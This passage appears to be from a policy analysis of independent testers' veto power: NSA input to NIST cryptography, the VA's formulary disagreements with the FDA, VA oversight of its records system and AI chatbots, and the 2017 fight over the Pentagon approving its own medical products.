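The NSA argues that codebreaking and defense belong in one agency because people who break into systems every day know which weaknesses matter, and can pass this on more easily to colleagues than to a separate agency. The history of civilian standards offers some support. The NSA's changes to DES protected it against a technique the rest of the world did not yet know. The agency also found a flaw in its own first Secure Hash Algorithm, which software uses to detect changes to a file, and supplied a better version. Rivest thought that the NSA had planted a trapdoor, but still ranked it first among possible advisers on technical ability alone.

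These examples are a good reason for NIST to ask for the NSA's advice, but they do not show that it should rely on the NSA's assurances. The NSA's warning that an algorithm is weak is fairly credible because the agency gives up a chance to exploit the weakness, but it may call an algorithm safe to protect its own access. NIST can act on a warning without trusting the agency's motives, as long as outside experts can check the replacement. With Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST had only the NSA's assurance that the points were safe.

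## What happens when the FDA approves a treatment and the VA disagrees?

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug or medical device in the United States. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national system of hospitals and clinics, then decides which approved drugs its doctors may routinely prescribe. If the VA disagrees with an approval, it can restrict the drug for its own patients, but the drug stays on sale everywhere else. The VA can't offer a drug that the FDA has refused, except in research that the FDA permits.

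The VA is an unusually well-informed user. It has pharmacists who read the trial evidence and records of what happens to patients who take a drug. It also pays for the drug and treats the side effects, so it has more reason to be skeptical than a military service that has wanted a weapon for years. The VA is more likely to be biased against a drug than for it, since it might turn down a useful one to save money.

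### How the VA's drug list works

In 1995 the VA had 173 separate drug lists, or formularies, according to briefing slides for Congress in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA emails containing key terms related to Spravato* (2021). It merged its regional lists into a national one in May 1997, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the VA National Formulary* (2000). The regions still kept their own lists until 2009, when the national list became the only one.

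When the FDA approves a new type of drug, the VA's central pharmacy office searches the literature and drafts a review. Two committees discuss the draft, clinicians around the country comment on it, and the committees then decide. In 2019 one committee, the Medical Advisory Panel, included 13 practicing VA physicians and 10 pharmacists from the central office. The other had 18 pharmacists representing the VA's regions. The slides rank safety first and effectiveness second, and the committees are supposed to consider cost only after both.

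VA Pharmacy Benefits Management Services explains in its guidance to staff that local hospitals cannot remove a drug from the national list. A doctor who wants an unlisted drug has to request an exception and explain why the patient needs it. The FDA can veto a drug, and the VA adds a weaker restriction that doctors can get past with a good enough reason.

The two agencies can disagree without either being wrong. The FDA mainly asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, often using placebo-controlled trials. The VA asks whether its own patients, who are mostly men and often elderly, would do better on the new drug than on the drugs it already offers.

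### Rosiglitazone, 2007

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. The VA added it to the national list in November 2003, according to *Geographic Variation in Rosiglitazone Use Surrounding FDA Warnings*. On May 21, 2007, the FDA warned that the drug might cause heart attacks. A pooled analysis of 42 trials had prompted the warning by suggesting an increase in risk of more than 40 percent (Orrico 2010).

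The FDA left the drug on sale, as its outside advisers had recommended, but its officials were still arguing about withdrawal that autumn, according to Fierce Pharma's *VA marks Avandia off formulary*. The VA took part because it had a seat on the FDA's 15-member Drug Safety Oversight Board. At a meeting on October 2, the VA's representative tried to persuade the other members to back withdrawal. Seven voted for it, one too few, according to Republican senator Chuck Grassley, whose account appears in *Rosiglitazone (Avandia) Deleted from VA Formulary for Diabetes* (2007).

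Two days later, the Medical Advisory Panel took rosiglitazone off the VA's list, according to AJMC's *The Avandia Saga*. VA Pharmacy Benefits Management's newsletter, *Ez-Minutes* (2007), cites several pooled analyses and a study of VA patients. These studies showed a "slight but consistently lower risk" of heart attack with pioglitazone, a similar drug. The VA stopped giving rosiglitazone to new patients, but existing patients could stay on it after discussing the risks with their doctors.

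The VA's removal of Avandia from its formulary had effects well beyond the VA, which accounted for about 8 percent of the drug's sales, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA removes Avandia from its formulary*. Two companies that manage drug benefits for more than 25 million people soon dropped it too, as Pharmaceutical Executive's *Avandia Dropped from Two Formularies* reports. In September 2010, the FDA severely restricted the drug on the same day that European regulators announced its removal from their market, according to Scientific American's *Avandia restricted in U.S., banned in Europe*.

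The VA had probably overestimated the danger. The FDA's restrictions seemed to confirm the VA's decision three years later, but in November 2013 the FDA lifted most of them because a new analysis of a large trial had not shown more heart attacks than with standard diabetes drugs. The VA's decision was still reasonable on the evidence of 2007, since it had a similar drug that looked safer and already advised doctors to try other types of drug before either one.

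The caution had a downside, however. On April 1, 2007, 95,539 veterans had a prescription for rosiglitazone. *FDA Warning and Removal of Rosiglitazone From VA National Formulary* (2013), a study led by Sherrie Aspinall of the University of Pittsburgh, found that more patients stopped taking it after the FDA's warning, and still more after the VA's decision. Among those who got no replacement, A1C, a measure of average blood sugar over several months, rose by 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.12 points among those who switched to another drug.

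### Esketamine, 2019

On March 5, 2019, the FDA approved esketamine for depression that other drugs had failed to relieve. Johnson & Johnson sells it as Spravato, a nasal spray related to the anesthetic ketamine. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Controversial anti-depression drug pushed by President Trump is nixed from VA's pharmacy*, the FDA accepted one successful short-term trial, though it usually requires two. Six people who took the drug in trials died, three by suicide, while no one on a placebo died. The FDA and the company said there was no evidence that the drug caused the deaths.

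VA employees told the Center that within 48 hours they were hearing that President Trump wanted the department to buy the drug. They were to treat the first patient within 90 days of the drug becoming available. Three of Trump's friends from his Mar-a-Lago club had been working with Johnson & Johnson and the VA on depression and suicide among veterans.

The VA moved quickly, before the committees that were supposed to judge the drug had reviewed it. On March 18 it told its clinics how to get the safety certification that the FDA required. It issued a press release on March 19, the day the drug became available, and formed a working group on March 25 to plan the drug's use.

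In May the committees postponed their decision so that staff could revise the documents in response to clinicians' comments. On June 12 Trump told the VA Secretary, Robert Wilkie, that the drug was "incredible" and offered to help negotiate the purchase. Eight days later the committees voted to keep it off the list. U.S. Medicine's *Political Issues Related to VA's Limited Approval of Esketamine for Depression* reports that doctors could still prescribe it case by case, with prior approval, after at least two other drugs had failed.

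The committees also decided to monitor how the drug worked in veterans and to bar the manufacturer from promoting it to VA staff. They planned to ask the company for a deal under which it might repay the VA when patients did not improve. On the day of the vote, ICER (2019), an independent institute that reviews the value of drugs, published an assessment that gave some support to their caution. ICER's experts considered the evidence good enough to show a benefit over placebo but worried about the lack of long-term data. The institute also calculated that a fair price would be 25 to 52 percent below the list price.

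The vote changed less than it might seem, because only clinics that could monitor patients for two hours after a dose could offer the drug anyway. The VA described the result as approval "on a non-formulary basis". The case is still good evidence that the committees were independent, because the White House could not get them to vote for the drug, even though it apparently got the VA to hurry its preparations.

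Both decisions could remain in effect because the FDA had allowed esketamine to be sold and the VA had only limited its own use of the drug. In January 2025 the FDA expanded its approval to let patients take esketamine without another antidepressant.

### Hydroxychloroquine, 2020

The drug list gave veterans much less protection against hydroxychloroquine. The FDA had approved this drug decades earlier for malaria, and doctors also used it for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Once the FDA approves a drug for one disease, doctors can generally prescribe it for another. VA hospitals already stocked hydroxychloroquine when Trump began promoting it as a treatment for Covid-19.

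On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized emergency use of hydroxychloroquine from the national stockpile for hospital patients with Covid-19 who could not join a clinical trial. The health secretary, Alex Azar, had wanted a program that would also reach people outside hospitals, according to U.S. Medicine's *Sickest Patients*. Two officials, Rick Bright and the FDA's Janet Woodcock, secured the narrower version.

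The VA had bought its own supply of hydroxychloroquine, including a bulk order worth $208,000. It explained in its *Information Sheet for Senator Charles E. Schumer regarding Hydroxychloroquine Use* that it expected a national shortage and also needed the drug for other diseases. It said it had never "encouraged or discouraged" its hospitals' use of the drug for Covid-19, according to WHYY's *VA says it won't stop use of unproven drug on vets*. Schumer, the Senate's top Democrat, asked whether the White House had pressured the VA, and the VA called such suggestions "preposterous" (KERO's *Schumer calls on VA to explain use of unproven drug on vets*).

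The VA's patient records provided some of the earliest evidence on the drug. Researchers used them to study all 368 men with confirmed Covid-19 who had died in a VA hospital or gone home from one by April 11, 2020. They left out the 17 women because the group was too small to analyze.

| Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Adjusted risk of death, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hydroxychloroquine | 158 | 18 (11.4%) | 1 (comparison group) |
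| Hydroxychloroquine | 97 | 27 (27.8%) | 2.61 (1.10 to 6.17) |
| Hydroxychloroquine and the antibiotic azithromycin | 113 | 25 (22.1%) | 1.14 (0.56 to 2.32) |

Doctors had tended to give the drug to sicker patients, who were more likely to die whatever they took. To adjust for this, the researchers estimated each patient's chance of getting each treatment from his age, other illnesses, vital signs and test results. But they could adjust only for what was in the records. They also left out patients who were still in the hospital, who might have fared differently.

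Experts were especially worried about giving hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin, yet patients on both drugs had nearly the same adjusted risk of death as untreated patients. The small number of patients or differences in how sick they were could explain this. The journal version, *Outcomes of Hydroxychloroquine Usage in United States Veterans Hospitalized with COVID-19* (Magagnoli, 2020), concluded only that the drug had not significantly reduced deaths or the need for ventilators.

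Randomized trials later supported this more modest conclusion. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* pooled 13 trials with 18,540 patients and found an 8 percent higher risk of death within 30 days, which was not statistically significant. Serious side effects were 24 percent more common. The VA records had correctly suggested that the drug did not help, but they made it look far more dangerous than it was. A user can spot a possible problem in its own data within weeks, but those data are a poor substitute for a randomized trial.

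The records also cast doubt on one of the VA's explanations. In May the department disclosed that it had given the drug to 1,300 Covid-19 patients. According to Good Morning America, Wilkie said that doctors prescribed it in the last stages of life in the "vast majority of cases." But 158 of the 210 men in the study who got the drug left the hospital alive. These early patients do not fit Wilkie's description, though some doctors may have become more selective after April 11.

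VA doctors gave hydroxychloroquine to 57 percent of the men in the study, which was not unusual. *Repeated cross-sectional analysis of hydroxychloroquine deimplementation in the AHA COVID-19 CVD Registry* found that 55 percent of Covid-19 patients in 85 American hospitals got it in March and April. That share fell to 5 percent in May and June, and below 1 percent in July and August. The FDA revoked the drug's authorization on June 15, after most hospitals had stopped using it.

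### Aducanumab, 2021

The VA disagreed with the FDA most clearly over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm for $56,000 a year. The FDA approved it on June 7, 2021, through accelerated approval, a faster route that lets a company show an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit before showing that patients get better. For aducanumab, that effect was a reduction in amyloid plaques, which are clumps of protein in the brain.

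The VA's pharmacists examined the same two trials. According to VA Pharmacy Benefits Management Services' *Aducanumab Monograph* (2021), Biogen had stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The main measure was an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, on which a higher score means worse dementia. Patients on the high dose did 0.39 points better than those on placebo in one trial and 0.03 points worse in the other.

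Even the better result was small. The VA's reviewers cited research suggesting that a change must be at least one point to matter to patients with mild cognitive impairment, and at least two points for those with mild Alzheimer's disease. Biogen could fairly object that these thresholds describe changes in individual patients, and that a small average benefit might grow over time. But a possible future benefit was a weak reason to use a drug with such common side effects. Scans showed brain swelling in 35 percent of patients on the high dose and 2.7 percent on placebo, and about a quarter of the patients with swelling on the drug had symptoms.

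The VA's pharmacists recommended against offering the drug to anyone with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Because the FDA had approved it, they allowed exceptions under strict conditions. The prescriber had to be a VA dementia specialist, the patient needed a genetic test and brain scans, and radiologists had to be available to check for swelling. A VA drug safety program was to monitor each case in real time.

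In August 2021 the VA confirmed that it would not add aducanumab to its list, citing the risk of harm and the lack of evidence that it helped patients think better (Reuters' *U.S. Veterans Health Administration turns down Biogen Alzheimer's drug* (2021)). The VA also told reporters that price was not the deciding factor, according to Citeline's *VA's Aduhelm Restrictions*. That claim is believable, since the medical evidence alone justified a refusal.

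The FDA had overruled its own senior advisers to approve the drug. Its defenders argued that patients had no other treatment that acted on the underlying disease. Critics replied that the FDA was exploiting the desperation of those patients and their families. In an editorial on The Hospitalist's website, the medical ethicist Cynthia Geppert broadly supported the VA but thought its analysis paid too little attention to patients' right to choose. In December 2022 a congressional report criticized an "atypical" FDA review and "corporate greed", according to BioWorld.

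Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, also proposed to pay for aducanumab only in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. The VA's judgment held up better than the FDA's, although the FDA never reversed its approval on the evidence.

### MDMA and the limits of the VA's choice

The VA has less freedom when it favors a treatment more than the FDA does. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is common among veterans, and existing treatments do not work for many of them. Lykos Therapeutics therefore asked the FDA to approve MDMA, the illegal drug known as ecstasy, for use alongside psychotherapy.

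In the second of the company's two main trials, 71 percent of patients who got MDMA with therapy no longer met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 48 percent who got a placebo with therapy. But most patients could tell which they had taken, so hope or disappointment may explain part of the difference. In June 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment was effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. The FDA refused approval that August and asked for another large trial.

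The VA could not add MDMA to its drug list, but it could help produce better evidence. In December 2024 it announced about $1.5 million over five years for a study of MDMA-assisted therapy in veterans with both PTSD and alcohol use disorder, at its hospitals in Rhode Island and Connecticut. Funding research is a sensible response for a user that thinks the tester may be too cautious, and it leaves the FDA's veto intact. The armed forces have sometimes tried to get around that veto.

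### Software that the VA judges for itself

The VA also uses technology that the FDA does not have to approve. A 2016 law excluded most electronic patient records from the FDA's definition of a medical device. General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside FDA rules if their makers do not market them for diagnosis or treatment. The VA uses these products, tests them and decides whether to approve them.

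The VA started using a new electronic records system from Cerner at its hospital in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020. In July 2022 the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog that publishes its findings, reported that when the software did not recognize the destination of a doctor's order for a test or referral, it sent the order to an "unknown queue." Hospital staff did not know the queue existed. More than 11,000 orders went there in about eight months, and the VA's own reviewers linked the problem to 149 cases of harm to patients.

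In one case, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but the order went to the queue and nobody scheduled it. The veteran later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and went into a psychiatric hospital. In April 2023, after the system had reached five VA medical centers, the department stopped further rollouts to fix the problems. No outside tester had to approve the system before doctors relied on it, though one might have missed the queue too.

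The VA gave its staff AI chatbots with even less testing. It lets them enter patients' health information into two general-purpose tools, its own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that the department had no formal way to identify or track the risks. The officials responsible for AI had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the tools for clinical use.

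The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. Reviewers found 135 prompts, or written instructions for the chatbots, that employees had shared in an internal app. Of these, 79 were for clinical work, mostly for writing notes in patients' records. The report cites a study in which 1.5 percent of an AI tool's output was invented, and 44 percent of those errors could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. That study did not test the VA's chatbots, so their error rate could be higher or lower.

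The VA treated a very similar tool, its Ambient AI Scribe, much more carefully. The scribe listens to appointments and drafts medical notes. The department classified it as "high-impact" under White House rules for federal AI, which required testing before use and monitoring afterwards. It did not classify the chatbots this way, although most of the clinical prompts asked them to do much the same job. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspector general rejected the analogy because a chatbot writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

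One AI leader at the VA said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The White House memo does tell agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and doctors are supposed to check what a chatbot writes, but the memo also requires precautions in proportion to the risk. The VA avoided those precautions by deciding how to classify its own tools, much as the Pentagon can avoid an independent test by keeping a weapon off the oversight list.

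The VA also had little chance of noticing the chatbots' mistakes. Its safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspector general found none that mentioned AI. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the chatbots were safe, because the system had no category for AI errors and the VA couldn't identify which records a chatbot had helped write. With drugs, the VA can at least compare patients who got a prescription with those who did not.

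The inspector general could not order the VA to stop using the chatbots, but its January warning had some effect. The VA gave the patient safety center a place on an AI subcommittee and began work on a reporting category for AI errors. In May the department agreed, in principle or in full, to all three of the inspector general's recommendations, with a target date of April 2027. A working group with co-chairs from the two offices that had promoted the chatbots will write new rules on testing before use, monitoring and penalties for misuse.

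## What happened when the Pentagon wanted to approve its own medical products?

The armed forces have pushed harder against the FDA's veto than the VA has. The VA's disputes with the FDA have mostly been over drugs the VA did not want. Military doctors need treatments for nerve gas, anthrax and battlefield bleeding, but often no approved product exists because few civilians need one. In December 2017 a defense act gave the Pentagon the power to authorize such products itself, but a second law signed the same day repealed that power. The FDA kept the decision but had to handle military requests faster.

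### Troops without a choice

Since 1962 the FDA has required proof that a new drug works, as well as proof that it is safe. According to Jeremiah Kelly's *Enhanced Engagement* (2023), agreements in 1964 and 1974 let the military's surgeons general approve classified drug studies themselves, but a third in 1987 ended this exemption. Kelly was an Army lawyer who later took part in the 2017 negotiations.

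Before the Gulf War, the Pentagon wanted to give troops two products that the FDA had not approved for the purpose. One was pyridostigmine bromide, a tablet that soldiers take in advance to limit harm from nerve gas, and the other was a vaccine against botulinum toxin. FDA rules treated both as experimental, so each soldier had to give informed consent. In December 1990 the FDA issued an interim rule that let its Commissioner waive this requirement at the Pentagon's request when combat made getting consent infeasible.

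The advocacy group Public Citizen challenged the rule in court and lost. The trial judge ruled that courts could not review the matter and would defer to the agency even if they could, according to a RAND history on GulfLINK, the Pentagon's website about Gulf War illnesses.

The FDA attached conditions to the waivers, and the military broke several of them. In July 1997 Michael Friedman, the FDA's lead deputy commissioner, wrote to the Pentagon that it had not given all the troops an information sheet about the tablets or properly collected reports of serious side effects. It had given the botulinum vaccine to volunteers, but the FDA could not verify that they had consented. The military had since repeated some of these mistakes in Bosnia with an experimental vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection. A Pentagon briefing had called that vaccine "very safe and extremely effective".

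Friedman suspected that the chain of command caused the trouble, because the medical officers who made promises to the FDA did not control the combat units that had to carry them out. The poor records also made it harder to investigate whether the tablets had contributed to veterans' illnesses. RAND found that the data did not support such a link.

The FDA then asked the public what to do about the rule. Of the 134 comments it received, 119 supported revoking the rule and two, including one from the Pentagon, supported keeping it as written, according to FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999).

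Congress had already moved the decision to the President, who since October 1998 has been the only person able to waive consent for troops in a military operation. Under a 1999 executive order, the Secretary of Defense must describe the threat and the FDA must report on the evidence for the drug before the President decides. A waiver lasts at most a year. The 1998 law let the President waive consent if getting it was infeasible, against the soldiers' own interests or against national security, but the current text allows a waiver only on national security grounds.

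This was a better protection than the 1990 rule. An FDA commissioner who refused the Pentagon on the eve of a war would have risked blame for any deaths from nerve gas. A President can refuse more easily, and one who agrees has to do so in writing.

The FDA also tried to reduce the need for waivers. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to nerve gas to see whether an antidote works, so in 1999 the agency proposed a rule for approving such products on other evidence. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress told the FDA to finish the rule, and the agency can now rely on animal studies.

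### The anthrax vaccine in court

The Pentagon began compulsory anthrax vaccination in 1998. By late 2004 the military had required more than a million personnel to get the shots and had punished or forced out some who refused, according to CIDRAP News' *Court ruling again stops anthrax shots for US soldiers*.

The FDA had licensed the vaccine long before, but it was unclear whether the license covered inhaled anthrax, the military's main worry, or only anthrax that enters through the skin. The FDA had received an expert panel's review by 1985 but had never issued a final decision. Six service members and civilian contractors sued. They relied on section 1107 of the military code, a 1997 law that Congress had passed because of the Gulf War. It covered drugs "unapproved for [their] applied use".

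The case went back and forth for two years:

- **December 2003:** In *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2003), federal judge Emmet Sullivan ordered the Pentagon to stop vaccinating troops without their consent. Within days, the FDA issued a final rule that the vaccine was safe and effective against inhaled anthrax.
- **January 2004:** Sullivan lifted the order, although he called the timing of the FDA's rule "arguably highly suspicious" in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2004).
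- **October 2004:** Sullivan threw out the FDA's rule because the agency should have taken another round of public comments. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2004) made compulsory shots illegal without consent or a presidential waiver.
- **Early 2005:** The FDA issued an emergency authorization that let vaccinations resume but allowed troops to refuse, as CIDRAP News' *FDA issues emergency order on military anthrax shots* (2005) reports.
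- **December 2005:** The FDA issued a new final order that the vaccine was safe and effective. The D.C. Circuit (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, then ruled that the injunction had dissolved by its own terms.

The court stopped compulsory vaccination for almost 14 months, but the FDA never opposed the Pentagon. In its appeal, the Pentagon argued that Judge Sullivan had overridden the FDA's scientific judgment, according to CIDRAP News' *DoD appeals judge's ban on mandatory anthrax shots* (2005). Sullivan required the FDA to finish its work properly before the military could rely on it.

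The courts were much less deferential than in 1991, probably because Congress had changed the law in between. The Gulf War plaintiffs challenged a rule the FDA had made under its own powers, while the anthrax plaintiffs could rely on a statute that required their consent.

### Emergency use authorization

The emergency order for the anthrax vaccine used a power that Congress had created in 2004. The FDA's older rules for experimental drugs were designed for research and required detailed study protocols, so they were poorly suited to a sudden attack. Emergency use authorization lets the agency allow the use of an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, outside a study.

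The process starts when a cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency or a significant risk of one. The Secretary of Defense makes this determination for military emergencies. The health secretary then declares that emergency authorizations are justified, and the FDA judges each product. It must find that the product may be effective against a serious or life-threatening condition, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. "May be effective" is a much lower standard than the one for ordinary approval.

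Troops can refuse a product under an emergency authorization unless the President waives that right. The Pentagon still accepted this limit during the Covid-19 pandemic, telling the Justice Department in 2021 that it could not require a vaccine under such an authorization without a waiver.

The 2004 law covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A soldier bleeding from a gunshot wound did not count.

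### The case for the Pentagon's own power

Severe bleeding is a leading cause of death among combat casualties. Plasma, the liquid part of blood, helps blood clot, but it needs refrigeration, and frozen plasma takes a long time to thaw. Freeze-dried plasma is a powder that a medic can carry and mix with water. The French military made a version that other countries had licensed, and American special operations troops were using it under the FDA's rules for experimental treatments.

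In the fall of 2017, the Pentagon feared a war with North Korea, in which ordinary units would also need freeze-dried plasma. It did not think a large force in combat could follow the rules for experimental products. Lawmakers were also frustrated by what they saw as FDA delays in approving the plasma, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Controversy erupts over plan to let Pentagon use unapproved drugs on battlefield* (2017).

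Section 716 of the annual defense bill would have let the Pentagon authorize unapproved medical products for use by troops abroad. A committee of outside health professionals would have advised the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Health Affairs, who would have had to consult the FDA but could have rejected its advice. The Pentagon would have both tested and approved products for its own use.

Kelly illustrates the military's reasoning with a *Forbes* column that argued regulators worry about approving a bad product but pay too little attention to the harm from delaying a good one. A soldier about to bleed to death, for example, has little reason to fear heart trouble years later.

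A hypothetical example shows why this argument has force. Suppose that 20 of every 100 soldiers with a certain wound bleed to death before they reach a hospital, and that dried plasma would save 6 of them but kill 1 through a bad reaction. A medic should clearly use it. In a hospital that already has ordinary plasma, the dried product might save no additional lives and still kill 1.

The example supports a different standard for the battlefield, but the FDA could apply that standard itself. Finding out whether the plasma saves six soldiers or none still takes trial data, manufacturing records and people who can interpret them.

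### The objections

Five former FDA commissioners made this point in a letter to Senator John McCain, who chaired the Armed Services Committee. They wrote that the Pentagon's advisory panel would probably lack expertise in drug manufacturing and would not see the raw data that companies give the FDA. The panel also could not order further studies once troops were using a product. The commissioners warned against assuming that a product late in development is likely to be safe and effective.

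Their objections were weaker for the French plasma, which foreign regulators had already reviewed. But section 716 also covered products without a foreign license.

FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb pressed Congress to reject the House provision allowing the Defense Department to approve medical products, as Brennan (2017) reports in *House Adds Provision to Allow DoD to Approve Medical Products*. The medical ethicist Moreno (2017) also called on Congress to drop it. Axios' *New deal would keep Pentagon out of product approvals* says the provision set off a "bipartisan rebellion" on the Senate health committee. Pink Sheet's *Battlefield Emergency Use Bill Faces Pushback From US FDA, Authorizing Committees* reports that senior Republicans on the committees that oversee the FDA opposed it too.

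### The compromise

When FDA and Pentagon leaders met on October 27, 2017, the FDA offered to treat the military's priority drugs and biological products as "breakthroughs", which get quicker and closer attention from reviewers. The Pentagon refused because the offer left out medical devices and did not extend emergency authorization to ordinary combat injuries.

After the White House intervened, the two sides agreed on a bill that included both. It passed the House on November 15 and the Senate the next day. The President signed it on December 12, along with the defense act that still contained section 716. Kelly writes that the Pentagon had its own authority "for a few short hours", but U.S. Congress' *Public Law 115-92* (2017) repealed the provision effective when the defense act took effect, so the Pentagon may never have legally had the power.

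| | Before | Section 716 | Public Law 115-92 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Other threats to troops abroad | The earlier four, plus other imminent, life-threatening risks to US forces |
| Who authorizes the product | FDA | Pentagon, after consulting the FDA | FDA |
| Help with speed | No special deadline | Pentagon sets its own pace | 45-day limit on one step; faster reviews; regular meetings |

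The 45-day limit covers only the health secretary's decision on whether to declare that emergency authorizations are justified, and it starts when the Secretary of Defense determines that there is a military emergency. The FDA has no deadline for judging the product itself, but the law requires it to speed up reviews at the Pentagon's request and to meet with the department twice a year about all the department's medical products. The head of the FDA's biologics center must also meet with the department every quarter about priorities such as blood products and vaccines.

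### Did the FDA move faster?

The FDA authorized the French plasma on July 10, 2018, about seven months after the law took effect. That is slow for a product the Pentagon wanted in case of an imminent war, but probably much faster than full approval would have been. Some of the earlier delay was not the FDA's fault, because until December 2017 it had no power to grant an emergency authorization for combat bleeding. Kelly adds that foreign manufacturers often have little reason to apply to the FDA, since the American market for such products is small.

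By March 2023 the FDA had approved or cleared ten other products on the military's priority list, by Kelly's count. They included a malaria drug, a treatment for burns and a blood test for concussion. A vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis was approved in August 2021, 24 years after Friedman's letter about Bosnia. The law does not account for all of this progress, since four of the ten approvals came in 2018 and those products must have been far along in development before it passed.

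Emergency authorization did not quickly lead to full approval of a dried plasma that met the military's needs. In August 2024, according to FDA records, the agency authorized a second freeze-dried plasma, again on an emergency basis. It could do so only if no adequate approved alternative was available.

Kelly, who saw the dispute from the military's side, writes that the arrangement is working but complains that the FDA reads the law too narrowly. The agency believes it can speed up military products only through its existing programs, while Kelly thinks Congress gave it broader powers. He also worries that troops in a major war could not meet the conditions on the French plasma, such as reporting side effects, which the military had failed to do in the Gulf War.

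Kelly's more ambitious proposal is a "military use only" category for products that trusted foreign regulators have approved. The FDA would not repeat the full review, so the proposal would reopen part of the 2017 settlement. The underlying complaint persisted in August 2026, when Hunnicutt (2026), a military health lawyer, objected in *The Intersection of FDA Regulations and DoW Operations* that section 1107 keeps foreign-approved products from troops in times of need. The presentation expressed Hunnicutt's personal views and did not ask for the Pentagon to be given the power it had sought in 2017.

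### Why did the FDA keep its authority?

The FDA's veto was in a statute, so the Pentagon could not remove it with a memo and had to go through Congress, which gave opponents time to organize. But the statute was not enough to protect the veto, since Congress enacted section 716. The FDA also had its full legal authority in 1990, and it used that authority to grant the Pentagon the waivers it wanted.

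The courts were not the reason for the outcome in 2017 either. They had enforced the law in the anthrax case, but they could not have stopped Congress from changing it.

The FDA's allies in Congress mattered more. Section 716 came through the defense bill and threatened the health committees' authority as well as the FDA's, so the committees' members had their own reason to fight it. Republicans controlled both chambers, which made opposition from senior Republicans hard to ignore.

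Yet these allies did not get the provision removed from the defense bill. A second law repealed it, and the Pentagon accepted that law only after the FDA improved its offer. The concession worked because the Pentagon's main complaints were about delay and a gap in the law, and the FDA could address both while still judging each product itself. A promise of faster reviews would have done much less to satisfy the Pentagon if the FDA had reviewed the French plasma and found it unsafe.

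## Which protections held under pressure, and which gave way?

In 2017 the FDA kept its authority over military medicines because the Pentagon could not take it without Congress. In 2025 Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff by at least half with a memo, without having to change any of the laws that gave the office its powers. The CMVP kept its veto over the encryption that agencies buy, but it had certified modules containing Dual_EC_DRBG, whose output the NSA could very probably predict.

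The table rates how well each tester's protections worked under pressure. "Held" means that a protection worked, "weakened" that it worked only in part, "failed" that it did not work, and "none" that the tester did not have it. Some ratings are close calls. For example, DOT&E's duty to publish counts as weakened rather than failed because Congress still gets the reports that the office took off its website.

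| Protection | DOT&E | CMVP | FDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place outside the user's department | Failed: it is outside the services, but the Defense Secretary could cut it | Held: no agency that buys modules runs the program | Held: the Pentagon had to go to Congress |
| Veto gate | Weakened: it covers only test plans, and for fewer programs than before | Weakened: agencies cannot waive it, but the backlog led to lighter reviews | Held: Congress repealed the Pentagon's bypass |
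| Report gate | Held: full-rate production still requires a report, though not a favorable one | None: it has a veto instead | Apparently never tested: the FDA must report before a President waives troops' consent |
| Protected budget and staff | Failed: one memo cut both | Weakened: it collects fees but still lost staff | Never tested in the disputes with the VA and the military |
| Own access to data | Weakened: the legal right survived, but the end of a contract disrupted access for two months | Failed: NIST could not check how the NSA chose the points in Dual_EC_DRBG | Weakened: companies supply raw data, but the military kept poor records in the Gulf War |
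| Duty to publish | Weakened: the annual reports left the public website | Held: certificates and the queue are public | Held: a court threw out the anthrax rule for lack of public comment |
| Limits on dismissal | Failed: they did not protect an acting director | None | None |
| Control of the standard | Held: the Director still approves test plans | Failed: NIST accepted the NSA's generator | Held: the FDA still judges each military product |

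The legal requirements for certification held up better than the funding, staff and records that testers needed to apply them. The worst failure involving a standard occurred at the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), although no user agency controlled the program.

### Does a veto last longer than a duty to report?

The requirement that programs wait for DOT&E's report has been law since the 1980s. It survived the Pentagon's attempt to reduce the office's authority in 1994 and the cuts of 2025. The FDA's veto came closer to a legal defeat, since Congress passed a provision letting the Pentagon bypass it, then repealed that provision.

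The two kinds of gate differ more when the tester is short of staff. Suppose a tester can do ten thorough reviews a year and 20 products arrive. If it has a veto, ten products have to wait and their makers will complain, which makes the shortage obvious. If it only has to report, it can write 20 reports with half the work in each, and the shortage is easy to miss because all 20 products can go ahead.

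The CMVP's queue was obvious, but NIST's interim certificates show that a short-staffed tester with a veto may still become less thorough. DOT&E's staff shortage was harder to see, and only a GAO review established how it had affected workload.

A veto also makes its holder easier to blame if people die because of a refusal, a risk the FDA faced before the Gulf War. A tester that only writes reports faces less pressure because someone else makes the decision. The FDA's veto counts as "held" because the agency kept it, even though it did not always use it well.

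The most useful comparison may be between the CMVP before and after 2002, when Congress ended agencies' power to waive the standard but the program continued. Counting the waivers agencies granted before then would show how much the change mattered.

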